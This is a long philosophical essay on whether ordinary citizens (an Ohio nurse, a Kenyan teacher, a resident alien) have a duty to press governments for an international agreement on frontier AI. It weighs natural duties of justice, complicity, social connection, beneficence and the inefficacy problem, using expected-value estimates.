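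Rawls doesn't explain what helping means for someone without power. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher, in *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, point out that a prime minister can cause an institution to exist and a rich lobbyist may be able to sway a prime minister. Most people can only make it slightly more likely that officials will act. Kok-Chor Tan, who writes about climate justice, therefore reads the duty as collective. Citizens together must bring about just arrangements, and each of them must do a share. To keep this from demanding too much, Tan adds that people need only concentrate on the background institutions of their own society, such as a national framework for restricting carbon emissions.

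For frontier AI, Tan's limit supports pressing for a treaty less directly than it supports pressing for a domestic law that requires companies to get approval before they train a model. An American could reply that the domestic law will work only if China has a similar one, so working for the American law means asking for talks about a Chinese one. But a Kenyan could not make this argument, since no Kenyan law governs a frontier developer.

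Buchanan (2007), in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, takes a wider view. He argues that the international legal system should aim at justice as well as peace, and that each of us has a limited duty to help ensure that all people, wherever they live, have access to institutions that protect their basic rights. An agreement that protected people from reckless AI development would be an institution of this kind. Like Rawls, Buchanan limits how much people must sacrifice to fulfill the duty.

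In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, the philosopher Laura Valentini accepts that there is a natural duty of justice but thinks it requires less of each person as more people neglect it, which is when it is needed most. She imagines John, a British shopkeeper who has come to believe that his country treats its poor unjustly. To do his fair share of reform, he would have to delay refurbishing his shop. If reform needs a critical mass and seven in ten of his fellow citizens will do nothing, he would lose the money for no purpose. Valentini concludes that justice then requires nothing of him. She also thinks that people who have done their share do not have to make up for those who have not, unless their country's idea of citizenship includes such a commitment.

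Valentini is writing about poverty, but the reasoning also applies to AI, where few people currently press their governments. John can dismiss an effort as pointless only if he can foresee with near certainty that it will fail. Until failure is obvious, he should also let others know that he is willing to act, because if everybody waits quietly, each will reasonably conclude that nobody else is interested. The nurse who writes to her senator may well achieve nothing, but neither she nor anyone else can be nearly certain of that now, when Trump and Xi have just promised joint guardrails and dozens of British parliamentarians support a ban.

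Valentini sees a deeper problem between countries, which is that no existing body can deliver global justice. In Valentini's example, a boulder traps a couple in a cave near some tourists who are having a picnic. The tourists could easily move it together, but none of them is willing to help and they all know it. By the time a rescue team arrives, the couple have brain damage. Valentini thinks the tourists are bad people but that none of them broke a duty to push, since pushing alone would have been useless. Similarly, it may be that nobody breaks a duty by failing to deliver global justice, and it would be unreasonable to blame the United Nations for not doing something it is unable to do.

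Many readers will feel that the tourists should at least have tried to persuade one another. Even if Valentini is right about them, frontier AI is an easier case than world poverty. Ending world poverty would probably require a new institution with power over nearly two hundred states. A deal on frontier AI depends mainly on the governments of China and the United States, which already exist and can act. Valentini allows that the efforts of actors as influential as China and the United States might not be futile.

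### Acting in the citizens' name

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by contributing to it, authorising it or taking part in it. If the American government wrongly exposes foreigners to a grave risk, and Americans share responsibility for what their government does, then complicity gives Americans, but not Norwegians, a reason to object.

Beerbohm (2012), in *In Our Name*, argues that living in a democracy carries a risk of complicity. Voters choose the people who wield the state's power, which makes them something like accessories when those people use it unjustly. Voting for the losing side doesn't clear them, since they still support and benefit from the same institutions, and neither does not voting. Beerbohm thinks this risk strengthens their obligation to take part in politics. On this view, the nurse is involved even if she ignores the matter. She should at least work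 out what she thinks about the risk from AI, tell her representatives which principles she wants them to respect, and protest if they go badly wrong.

Voters probably have too little control to be accessories. Few Americans who voted in 2024 were choosing an AI policy, and none could have known what Trump would say to Xi in Shenzhen. The government's own part is also mostly indirect, because companies build the systems and the state allows it. People who think mainly about their own complicity might also look for ways to avoid blame, which may not make anyone safer.

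Anna Stilz argues that citizens can't secure their freedom without a state, so they authorise a decent democratic state whether or not they ever agreed to join it. When that state acts on a reasonable view of their rights and gets things badly wrong, they share responsibility for the result, even if they opposed the decision. Stilz calls this *task-responsibility*, a duty to help put things right that implies no blame. Without it, she thinks, states could do terrible harm and leave nobody answerable. Steinhoff's *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action* criticises this view. It also reports Stilz's clarification that if a state that has done wrong sets up no scheme of reparations, its citizens have a moral duty to "advocate politically" for one, or perhaps to pay compensation themselves.

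That is very close to a duty to press the government over AI, except that Stilz is writing about harm that has already happened. Nobody could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed most of humanity, so here a duty to repair the harm would have to be a duty to prevent it. The extension seems reasonable, since a woman who must pay for whatever her dog destroys has a good reason to mend her fence.

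Steinhoff denies that people can authorise something they never agreed to. He imagines a Philosopher's Protection Agency that enrols a philosopher against his will, charges him fees and guards him better than the police do. One day it mistakenly decides that his neighbour is planning to shoot him and takes the neighbour's gun. By Stilz's reasoning, the philosopher has authorised the agency and must help to compensate the neighbour, which seems absurd. Steinhoff doesn't think that elections change this. A restaurant owner who may vote on which mafia boss extorts money from him doesn't authorise the extortion by choosing the lesser evil.

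The agency example is convincing, since benefiting from protection isn't the same as agreeing to it. The mafia example is less convincing, because citizens of a working democracy can do more than choose their boss. They can stand for office, campaign to change the rules and sometimes win. Steinhoff also argues that Stilz's theory is mostly redundant. Stilz already believes that citizens must obey the law, including laws that require or forbid paying reparations, so the theory adds a duty only where the law leaves the choice to them. But a democracy leaves people free to decide whether to lobby about AI, so even on Steinhoff's reading, Stilz's theory could add a duty to advocate.

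Avia Pasternak bases citizens' responsibility on participation rather than authorisation. According to Schwenkenbecher's *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Pasternak thinks that people who vote and obey the law, knowing that this helps to keep the state going, are taking part in a joint project. They are therefore co-authors of what the state does and must accept a share of the costs when it does wrong, whether or not they are to blame. Schwenkenbecher uses the Iraq war to show how far this goes. Polls in 2003 found that more than 90% of Spaniards opposed their government's decision to join the war, yet on Pasternak's account they would still have had to help pay compensation.

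Pasternak makes exceptions for people whom the state forces to take part or profoundly deceives, and for people who feel deeply alienated from it. Schwenkenbecher thinks the exception for alienation is too generous, because it also covers people who feel alienated only because of a conspiracy theory they believe.

If an American AI system caused a disaster in Indonesia, Pasternak's account implies that most American taxpayers should help pay for it, including any who had campaigned for years to prevent it. On Beerbohm's account, citizens can reduce their complicity by speaking up, but on Pasternak's they would still share the cost, which gives them a reason to care whether their protest succeeds.

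Steinhoff replies that a person can belong to a group without taking part in everything it does. Suppose one juror votes to convict a serial killer, the other eleven vote to acquit, and under local law the split sets him free. He then kills again. The lone juror was a member of the jury, but it would be odd to say that she helped to release him or that she owes the victim's family compensation. A defender of Pasternak could answer that countries need some way to pay their debts, and that billing only those who supported a policy would be far too complicated. That may justify the tax, but it doesn't show that every taxpayer took part in the policy.

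Holly Lawford-Smith denies that ordinary citizens are part of the state in the relevant sense. As de Haan and Schwenkenbecher explain, she distinguishes a state that includes its citizens from one made up only of its agencies and institutions, and argues that only the second can weigh moral reasons and act on them. When it does wrong, she blames the people who work for it, in proportion to their role, and not the public. An official who decides which models to test would then be responsible for American AI policy, while most citizens would not. Oddly, if the nurse worked in a veterans' hospital, which the federal government runs, she would bear a little responsibility for AI policy that a nurse in a private hospital would not. Lawford-Smith answers that state employees chose their jobs, whereas hardly anyone chooses their country.

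Complicity is too disputed to support the duty alone, and it applies to some citizens more than others. Stilz's argument covers only democracies, and Pasternak exempts people whom the state forces to take part, so neither supports much of a duty for Chinese citizens, although any serious agreement needs China. But if Steinhoff and Lawford-Smith are right, they show only that the nurse is innocent of what her government does. She may still have a duty to act, just as a passer-by who didn't push a child into a pond may still have to pull the child out.

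### Taking part without being to blame

Iris Marion Young thought the search for culprits was often a mistake. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she looks at injustices that arise even though most of the people involved follow the rules and have ordinary aims. The shopper wants a cheap shirt, the retailer wants to match a competitor's price, and the factory owner wants to keep the contract. Together they sustain a system in which the people who sew the shirts work long hours in dangerous buildings. On Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions help to sustain such a system shares a responsibility to change it. They don't have to feel guilty, but they have to work with others, because no shopper can reform an industry alone. Since the responsibility comes from taking part in the system, it extends across borders when the system does.

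The race to build frontier AI has a similar structure. Investors want a return, each company fears that a less careful rival will get there first, and each government fears other countries' companies. Customers pay for the most capable model they can afford, and savers own shares in the developers through pension funds they never look at. Each of them acts understandably, but together they may create a danger that hardly anyone wants. On this view, cancelling a subscription isn't enough. If the incentives are the problem, the people who sustain them have to help change the rules, and for frontier AI that means rules in more than one country.

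Almost everybody now has some connection to AI, which raises the question of whether the model can guide anyone's actions. Young admits that a theory can't supply "a method for calculating what to do", in a passage that de Haan and Schwenkenbecher quote. She offers four considerations to help people judge their own share: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. These matter more to how much a person owes than to whether that person owes anything.

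Martha Nussbaum made a sharper criticism in her foreword to Young's book. If a man has a responsibility to help change a system and ignores it for ten years, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to blame him for that. Nussbaum seems right, and the model still works with this correction. The nurse isn't to blame for the race just because her hospital uses an AI system to write up its notes, but if she has a duty to speak up and never does, others may criticise her for staying silent.

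Young had in mind people who are already suffering, whereas most of the harm people fear from frontier AI hasn't happened. Her model therefore applies to little in frontier AI if only actual harm counts, but it applies now if it is already unjust to put people at serious risk without giving them a say.

### Preventing great harm

The passer-by at the pond comes from Peter Singer, who used the case in 1972 to argue that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so with little sacrifice. This is a duty of *beneficence*, and it doesn't depend on any connection to the person in trouble or to whoever caused the trouble.

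Valentini explains how charity differs from justice. Suppose Jenny runs a company that delivers food to disabled people, and Carl has paid for a delivery. Carl can demand his food, and the state may make Jenny hand it over. Now suppose Carl is a hungry stranger whom Jenny meets abroad. She would be wrong to ignore him, but he has no right to her food, and he should be grateful if she gives it to him. Forcing her to give it would wrong her to some extent.

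In Valentini's view, people can have duties of beneficence even where they have no duties of justice. John the shopkeeper has kept the money that reform would have cost him, so he can and should give more to Oxfam. When changing institutions is clearly the most effective way to help, beneficence can require people to work for that change, and even to do more than their fair share.

For frontier AI, the duty to help others is the simplest of these grounds. It needs no theory of the state, so someone who rejects everything Beerbohm, Stilz and Pasternak say could still accept it. If a few evenings of effort have a reasonable chance of making a catastrophe less likely, anyone has a strong reason to make that effort for the sake of the people whose lives are at stake. No particular Indonesian has a right to have the nurse write to Congress, though others could fairly criticise her if she never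 helped anyone.

But beneficence doesn't favor AI over other causes. A man who spends his evenings raising money for malaria nets is helping people who would otherwise certainly fall ill, and he has no reason to stop unless he could do more good by lobbying about AI. Whether he could depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much one person can change, and people disagree about both. AI advocacy is therefore one good way among several to meet a general duty. Beneficence comes closer to requiring it of people who can do much more about AI than about anything else. It also comes closer to requiring actions that take too little time to interfere with other good work, such as answering when a candidate asks what matters to you.

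Beneficence and justice can also give people reason to support different agreements. Someone who cares only about preventing harm might support a treaty that the United States and China impose on every other country, if it would work. The natural duty of justice gives no reason to support such a treaty, although it would give reason to work to make it fairer.

### Can a whole citizenry have a duty?

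Tan's version of the natural duty is an example of what de Haan and Schwenkenbecher call the Simple View. On this view, citizens have a collective duty to create or promote just institutions, and each citizen has a duty to do their part. This works well for a referendum, such as Ireland's 2018 vote on whether to legalise abortion. Anyone who thinks that justice required legalisation can say that the Irish people had a duty to bring it about and that each voter's part was to vote yes. The Simple View runs into difficulty with an agreement on frontier AI, because there is no referendum in which citizens can do their part by voting for it.

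One difficulty is that the Simple View doesn't specify whether citizens inherit the duty as parts of the state or have it because together they could correct the state's failure. If they inherit it, they may have to carry it out within their role as citizens, by voting, petitioning and lobbying. In that case, people who break the law by blocking the entrance to a data centre would not be fulfilling the duty, even if they were right to do so for some other reason. If citizens have the duty because they could correct the failure, their role sets no such limit. The Simple View also leaves open whether residents who aren't citizens share the duty.

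It is also unclear whether a citizenry can have a duty at all. Many philosophers think that only agents can have duties, and that an agent must be able to understand moral reasons and control what it does. A state or a university arguably qualifies, because it has procedures for making decisions and people to carry them out. The American people have no such procedures of their own. They can elect a president through the state's procedures, but they cannot meet and decide as a group to support a treaty. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher describe three ways around this problem.

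Some philosophers, including Bill Wringe, reject the requirement and say that a group can have a duty without being an agent. The American people could then have a duty to bring about an agreement on AI, just as the Simple View says. But it becomes hard to say which groups can have duties. Anyone who thinks a citizenry can have them has to explain why left-handed people, as a group, can't.

Schwenkenbecher proposes that people can hold a duty jointly even if the group they form is not an agent. They do so when each of them has reason, on conscientious reflection, to believe that something they can do together is morally best. Each must also have reason to treat the problem as one for "us" and be able to work out an individual part from there, and the group must be capable of succeeding. A lifeboat crew fits these conditions better than a nation does. A rancher in Texas may not see AI campaigners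 in San Francisco as part of the same "us". Reasonable people disagree about which agreement would be best, and even those who agree can't easily work out from "we should have a treaty" what each of them should do.

Stephanie Collins and Lawford-Smith, among others, assign duties only to the individuals in a group, not to the group as such. Each person has a duty to contribute to a common effort or to help start one. On this view, no one has a duty to produce the result itself, so if everybody makes an honest effort and no treaty follows, nobody has failed in their duty.

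With frontier AI that drawback is small, because states can have the duty to reach an agreement while individuals have a duty to help bring it about. This reading also best fits Cripps's idea of a promotional duty, and it avoids the problems of the left-handed people and the missing "us". De Haan and Schwenkenbecher note that on all three readings individuals have some duty to contribute to solving large collective problems. The choice of reading affects who has failed if states reach no agreement, but it hardly affects whether the nurse should write her letter.

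A citizen would still need to know what to contribute to. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher distinguish collective action in which people can do their parts separately from the kind in which they must keep adjusting to one another, as two people do when they carry a piano upstairs. A large unorganised group can manage the first kind if its members know of a plan that sets out what each of them should do. For example, ten thousand constituents can all write to their representatives about the same bill without meeting. They cannot draft rules for inspecting data centres that way, so they need organisations to do it for them.

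Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence already has such a plan, since there are bills to support in London and Washington. Someone who wants only an incident line and shared testing may find it harder to find a campaign to join. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher mention the view that people have less reason, or none, to do their part when no joint effort exists, though they don't necessarily share it. It would be strange if the most modest and best-supported requests created the weakest duties merely because nobody had organised a campaign for them. For someone with no campaign to join, the duty may begin with asking an existing organisation, such as a union or professional body, to take up the matter.

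A joint effort can also go wrong after it starts. During the pandemic, people who marched for civil liberties sometimes marched alongside others with quite different aims, and the public couldn't tell them apart. A march against AI might bring together people who want inspections in China, people who want to keep their jobs and people who think the talk of catastrophe is a marketing trick. A minister would learn very little from it about what the marchers wanted. If a joint effort is likely to fail, a conscientious person may do better to spend the time on something else.

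De Haan and Schwenkenbecher still do not reject the duty. They think it remains pro tanto and usually imperfect, that nobody should enforce it, and that it may determine what a person must actually do in fewer cases than its supporters expect.

### Three people

The nurse in Ohio pays American taxes and votes in most elections. A teacher in Nakuru, Kenya, also votes, in a country with no frontier developers. The third person is an Indian citizen who has lived in Seattle for eight years as a permanent resident. He tests software and pays American taxes, but he can't vote in American national elections.

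| Ground | American taxpayer | Kenyan voter | Resident alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural duty of justice (Tan) | Yes | Only through Kenya's own institutions | Probably |
| Natural duty of justice (Buchanan) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complicity | Disputed | Hardly at all | Weakly, if at all |
| Social connection (Young) | Yes | Depends on her links with the industry | Yes |
| Beneficence | Yes, as one good cause among several | The same | The same |

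Every ground for the duty applies to the nurse, though complicity applies only if Lawford-Smith and Steinhoff are wrong. She also has the most direct access to a government that matters, because her senators vote on laws that bind American developers, and a treaty in the full constitutional sense would need the Senate's consent.

The teacher shares no blame for what American and Chinese companies build. At worst, her own government stayed silent when it could have spoken, which might be a failing but is not much of a wrong for her to be complicit in. Young's model applies to her if she works in the industry, for example by labelling training data in the evenings, as some Kenyans do for American companies. Otherwise her duty rests on beneficence and on Buchanan's version of justice, and it would be a duty to ask Kenya's leaders to speak up in the UN's talks on AI. But she is also one of the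 people at risk. If the United States wrongs foreigners by exposing them to that risk, she has a claim against the American government that the nurse doesn't have, and in pressing it she would be standing up for herself as much as doing a duty.

The software tester is the hardest case for the theories of complicity. He has no vote, so Beerbohm's argument about choosing representatives doesn't apply to him, and under American rules he isn't a member of the state, which Pasternak's account requires him to be. Yet he chose to live in the United States, while the nurse was born there. If responsibility comes from joining in willingly, he looks more responsible than she does, which suggests that these theories depend on legal status more than they should. The other grounds do apply to him. He is subject to American law, his work and savings probably support the AI industry, and he can help prevent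 harm as well as anyone, for instance by writing to a member of Congress. He also remains an Indian citizen, and India signed the November declaration on AI supply chains, so he can press the Indian government too about whether its partnerships will ever include China.

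## Can a person be obliged to act when one voice changes almost nothing?

The nurse in Ohio might accept everything said so far and still see no point in writing to her senator. His office gets thousands of letters, most of them about other things, and he won't be in the room when American and Chinese officials meet. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, and most of their work on it concerns climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car out on a sunny Sunday just for fun. Simplified, his argument runs like this:

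1. A person has a duty to do something in order to prevent a harm only if doing it would make a difference to that harm.
2. Global warming will be just as harmful whether or not one person goes for a Sunday drive.
3. So nobody has a duty to give up the drive in order to prevent global warming.

The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding. The water adds to the flood, but the people downstream are no worse off. He admits that an act can cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. If three people could push an occupied car off a cliff and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins in still helps to kill the passenger. But the driver, unlike the sixth person, does not intend harm and is not doing anything unusual.

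Sinnott-Armstrong does think people have a duty to get governments to deal with climate change. In his own example of a cracked bridge, like the town council's, a resident need not fill in a crack herself, but she should encourage the government to repair it. He thinks it is better to enjoy the Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against it.

The second premise looks just as true if "a letter to a senator" replaces "a Sunday drive", so it is hard to see how he can stop there. Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, argues that either both duties hold or neither does. A protest would have been just as effective with one fewer marcher. Useful political action also takes effort, because people have to learn what they are supporting, and a 2009 poll found that only 24% of Americans knew what "cap and trade" was. Freiman takes no position on whether futility defeats either duty.

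Hindriks (2023), in *When to Start Saving the Planet?*, adds that the argument would excuse governments too. If duties require control over the outcome, a state that cannot solve a problem alone has no duty to help solve it with others. Britain cannot prevent a disaster caused by an American or Chinese system, so Burnham would have as good an excuse as the nurse. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, again defend the Sunday drive but credit Cripps with successfully defending the political duty. Hindriks replies that Cripps shows only that political acts often work better than private ones.

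Few philosophers accept the sceptical conclusion, even for private life. *Climate Change and Individual Duties*, Fragnière's review of the debate, finds that most writers think individuals have at least some duties about climate change but disagree about which ones and how demanding they are.

### A small chance of a large difference

One reply denies the second premise. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth one causes a farm to raise and kill another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know how many have been sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a single bird after each sale.

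If *n* people act and one of the acts, nobody knows which, triggers a total harm *B*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. If the acts together also bring a benefit *g*, each brings *g*/*n*. When *B* is larger than *g*, each act does more harm than good in expectation, although nearly all of them do no harm. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. If a government ignores the first 9,999 letters and responds to the next one, each writer has a small chance of having sent the letter that prompted the response.

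Elections are the best-studied case. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state forecasts from the week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate a voter's chance of deciding it. They multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be needed to win by the chance that the state's own vote would then be tied. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance, and voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance.

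These chances are small, but the number of people affected is large. Toby Ord proves in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that in a simple election, the chance that one vote decides the result cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters. The proof assumes that the result isn't a foregone conclusion and that the forecast of vote shares has a single peak. As a country grows, the chance shrinks, but the number of people who benefit from the better government rises about as fast. If a better president were worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, a 1 in 60 million chance of electing one would be worth about $570 in total.

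Barnett, in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, concludes that it is often rational to vote to affect the result. His argument requires that the average citizen gain at least twice what the voter gives up by voting, and that the chance of casting a decisive vote be high enough. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, agree that voting is commonly dismissed as pointless too hastily, but think Barnett moves too quickly over one premise, leaving it unclear how often his reasoning works.

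The main objection to Kagan is that a single act may have far less than a 1 in *n* chance of triggering anything. Budolfson (2018) raises this objection against Kagan and others in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*. A factory farm is so large that one purchase is very unlikely to change its output. The problem is worse for emissions, because if one drive did push the atmosphere past a threshold, another driver would have done so a moment later.

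Letters to politicians can have the same defect. If the nurse doesn't write the ten-thousandth letter, the one that would persuade a senator, someone else may write it the next morning. A deadline changes this, because votes that arrive after polling day don't count and a letter that arrives after a committee has voted is probably wasted. So the expected-value case for pressing a government is clearest before a particular decision, such as a vote on a bill or the drafting of a summit declaration.

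### What one person's effort might be worth

Suppose that 100,000 active citizens together raise the chance of an effective agreement on frontier AI by one percentage point. Each citizen's average share of that increase is 0.01 ÷ 100,000, or one in ten million, which is about the chance a voter in New Mexico had of deciding the 2008 election. Suppose also that the agreement would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by five percentage points, a much smaller cut than Greenblatt expects from a nearly ideal agreement. The agreement would then save 400 million lives in expectation, and each citizen's average share would be 40 lives.

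All of these numbers are assumptions, so the table below also shows the results under much less favourable ones. In the right-hand column, the reduction in risk is a thousand times smaller. The lower rows include only the citizen's compatriots.

| Whose lives count | Agreement cuts the risk by 5 points | Agreement cuts the risk by 0.005 points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (8 billion) | 40 | 0.04 |
| Americans only (about 340 million) | 1.7 | 0.0017 |
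| Britons only (about 69 million) | 0.35 | 0.00035 |

Even 0.0017 lives is worth about $12,000 at the $7 million a life that Shulman and Thornley use. An American who thought the danger was small and cared only about other Americans would still have a good reason to give up a few evenings. Someone who cared only about herself would not, because even on the more favourable assumption, her effort lowers her own chance of dying by one in 200 million, which is worth three or four cents at the same rate. A campaign of this kind therefore has to rely on people who care about others.

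The table counts only one benefit and no harms. Suppose the agreement also delayed medical advances that would have saved 10 million people. Each campaigner's share of that loss would be one life, which would reduce the figure of 40 to 39 but turn 0.04 into a net loss of 0.96 lives. The case for campaigning for an agreement that slows AI down is therefore much more sensitive to such harms if the danger is slight than if it is serious. This problem doesn't arise for an incident line, which would not delay medical advances.

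Campaigns can also backfire. One might make AI a partisan issue, so that half the Senate rejects any treaty the other half supports. Or it could produce a bad agreement that restricts careful developers but not reckless ones. If *q* is the chance that a campaign does as much damage as it would otherwise have done good, each person's share is 40 × (1 − 2*q*) lives. That is 20 lives if *q* is 25%, zero if it is 50%, and a loss of 8 lives if it is 60%. If a backfire would do twice as much damage as success does good, the share falls to zero when *q* is only one in three.

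Larger stakes don't strengthen the case for acting here, because they increase the possible loss as well as the possible gain. If someone has no idea whether a campaign does more good than harm, this calculation gives her no reason to join it, however many lives are at risk. She would do better to find out more, or to support a request that is less likely to go wrong.

Another problem with the figure of 40 is that it is an average share, while the nurse should care about the difference her own effort makes. Kagan himself warns against confusing the two. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. The fifth person saves nobody by staying, but crediting each person with five lives would justify him in staying even if he could have gone to save someone else who will otherwise die.

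A person's own effect can differ from the average in a campaign as well. Suppose politicians don't notice the first 20,000 people, the next 60,000 produce the whole percentage point, and the last 20,000 are unnecessary. A person in the middle group then contributes 67 expected lives and everyone else contributes none. Someone who has no idea which group she belongs to has a 60% chance of being in the middle, so her expected contribution is 60% of 67, which is 40 again. The average is a fair guide to her own effect only if she has no idea which group she is in. If she knows that a campaign already has more volunteers than it can use, her own effect may be close to zero, and she should look for a campaign that is short of people. Experiments can partly settle how much, if at all, politicians respond to letters.

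### Can a one in ten million chance create a duty?

Even if the arithmetic is right, a duty to give up an evening for a one in ten million chance of success may seem absurd. Budolfson and Freiman think people are permitted to ignore chances this small when acting on them requires a real sacrifice. Freiman points out that a licensed pilot may fly a helicopter for fun even though it could conceivably crash into a school assembly. By the same reasoning, someone may spend the weekend at the beach with her family instead of studying candidates' environmental policies. He compares that choice to buying a pack of gum instead of a lottery ticket for an environmental charity.

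But people don't ignore every chance of that size. The United States has a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so an eight-mile drive carries roughly a one in ten million chance that somebody dies. Nobody thinks a parent may leave a toddler unbuckled on such a drive because the danger is too small to count. Buckling the child takes only a few seconds, and a parent owes a child special care, so the example shows only that a chance this small can matter morally when the loss would be terrible and the precaution is easy.

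Ignoring small chances also works badly for groups. If each of 100,000 people treats her own chance of making a difference as zero and stays at home, together they forgo a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of an agreement. On the assumptions above, that rise would save 4 million lives in expectation, so anyone advising the whole group would tell them to act.

One of Budolfson's own examples seems to support a political duty. People are running in a stampede that will kill bystanders, and anyone who stops will be trampled to death. Each runner holds a button, and if more than half press, everyone falls harmlessly asleep. Each runner has a duty to press the button, though not to stop running. Companies and governments that fear their rivals are in much the same position. Freiman replies that the example leaves out the odds and the effort required. If a runner had to spend all Saturday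 pressing the button for a 1 in 60 million chance of stopping the stampede, it is doubtful that she would be obliged to do it. His reply is strong against a demand for whole weekends, but much weaker against a request for an hour before an important vote.

The more serious worry is that multiplying tiny chances by vast stakes can justify almost anything. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. Each time Pascal doubts him, he promises more, until even a minuscule chance that the mugger is honest seems to make it rational to hand over the wallet.

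The case for pressing governments on AI differs from Pascal's mugging in two ways. We know how citizens can influence governments, since campaigns have sometimes changed laws and treaties, whereas only the mugger's word connects Pascal's wallet to the reward. The stakes are also limited, because the calculation counts only the 8 billion people alive today. Adding trillions of possible future people could make any absurdly small chance look compelling, whether of success or of backfiring. A duty that depends on those trillions would be open to Bostrom's worry.

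Like beneficence, expected value doesn't by itself favour AI over other causes. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, a share of 0.04 lives does no more good than giving that charity $200.

### Helping without making the difference

Julia Nefsky rejects the first premise instead. She thinks an act can make real progress towards an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she says a woman voting for Hillary Clinton may see her vote as a step towards Clinton's victory without believing that it will decide the election. When someone points out that it won't, the woman may say instead that she is voting out of civic duty or to show support, but Nefsky thinks her original view was right.

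*Individual Climate Justice Duties* (Cripps 2020) sets out three conditions for an act to help in this sense. The outcome must be uncertain, it must depend partly on whether enough people act in this way, and it must be uncertain whether enough of them will. Pressing for an agreement on AI seems to meet all three conditions in December 2026. A letter asking a government to sign a treaty it has already signed would meet none of them.

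In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives troubling results in some cases. He adds that if people do sometimes have a reason to act when they cannot make a difference, it isn't the reason she identifies. It is certainly puzzling how an act can help if everything would have been the same without it. The account also doesn't settle how strong the reason is. If helping counted equally whatever its likely effect, the nurse would have as much reason to sign a nearly hopeless petition as a promising one. The obvious fix is to give more weight to help that is more likely to matter, but that brings back the expected value that Nefsky hoped to do without.

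Nefsky's account of what kind of duty people have is more convincing. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she compares Ms Lavish, who heats an indoor pool and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips can cause the same emissions as one of Lavish's and give the same pleasure. If expected value determines whether a trip is wrong, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Calling both wrong would forbid Green's hiking trip, which seems far too strict, but calling neither wrong would mean that Lavish is doing nothing wrong. Nefsky concludes that the duty is imperfect, meaning that people must keep their emissions low enough over time, but no single drive need be wrong.

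She notes that the inefficacy problem also affects petitions and protests, and the same solution works for them. Suppose one woman writes to her representative about AI twice a year but skips a march to go hiking, while her neighbour ignores the subject for a decade. If each person's attendance at the march were really worth 40 lives, then by a strict calculation the woman was wrong to skip it. It is much more plausible that she has done her part and that the neighbour, unless he was busy with something equally important, has not. Voting may be an exception. Each person has only one chance to vote in a given election, so someone who thinks citizens owe a fair share of effort can say that this share includes voting for the less harmful candidate, at least for citizens who know enough to judge.

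### Campaigning, restraint or direct help

In *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, Cripps considers people who have failed to act together, such as uncoordinated holidaymakers who see a drowning child they could save only if most of them helped. Besides the promotional duty to get a collective effort going, each person might have two others. A *mimicking* duty is to do what a fair collective scheme would assign you if one existed, which for climate change mostly means cutting your own emissions. A *direct* duty is to protect the victims or reduce the harm yourself or with a few like-minded people, for instance by paying for flood defences.

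Cripps ranks promotion first because it is more effective, more efficient and fairer. A holidaymaker who wades out to where his place in a human chain would have been does the child no good if nobody else is there, but he might save her by shouting to the others. The same effort usually achieves more when people coordinate it. A common scheme can also make the unwilling do their share, while mimicking leaves all the work to the conscientious. Direct duties come second, because victims may need help before any scheme exists. She sees green living mainly as a way to encourage others and avoid looking like a hypocrite.

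Collins, in *Climate Obligations and Social Norms*, complains that promotional duties leave people with innumerable options and little guidance. Cripps partly answers such worries in a later chapter. She asks people to work with others who are already motivated, to consider their skills and what other people will probably do, and to change course as the facts change. In her example, 20 people on the mainland want to rescue 50 from an island before a storm. One big boat would probably be best, but in some weather only small boats could make the crossing. A good mechanic who sees everyone rushing to the big boat may do more by preparing a small one. Likewise, someone who finds most AI campaigners working for a ban on superintelligence might do more good by supporting incident lines or shared testing.

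Cripps admits that gathering all this information could use up everything a person owes before they have done anything else. She proposes approximating and letting existing groups do much of the comparing, which seems sensible. But her ranking of efforts assumes that some effort is worthwhile. To defend that assumption, she relies on either expected value or Nefsky's idea of helping, so she does not offer an independent solution to the inefficacy problem.

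### Forming a group that can act

Collins thinks that when people could prevent a harm together but no existing group can, each of them must take steps towards forming a group that can. This duty partly avoids the problem that one person's action changes almost nothing, because one person can often take those steps, for example by calling other bystanders over to help with a fallen tree.

This argument works less well for a whole nation, because one recruiter has as little effect on a mass movement as one voter has on an election. But movements consist of smaller groups, and one person can easily decide whether a hospital's union branch discusses AI. On the average figures above, a nurse who persuades nine colleagues who would not otherwise have taken part adds 360 expected lives to her own 40.

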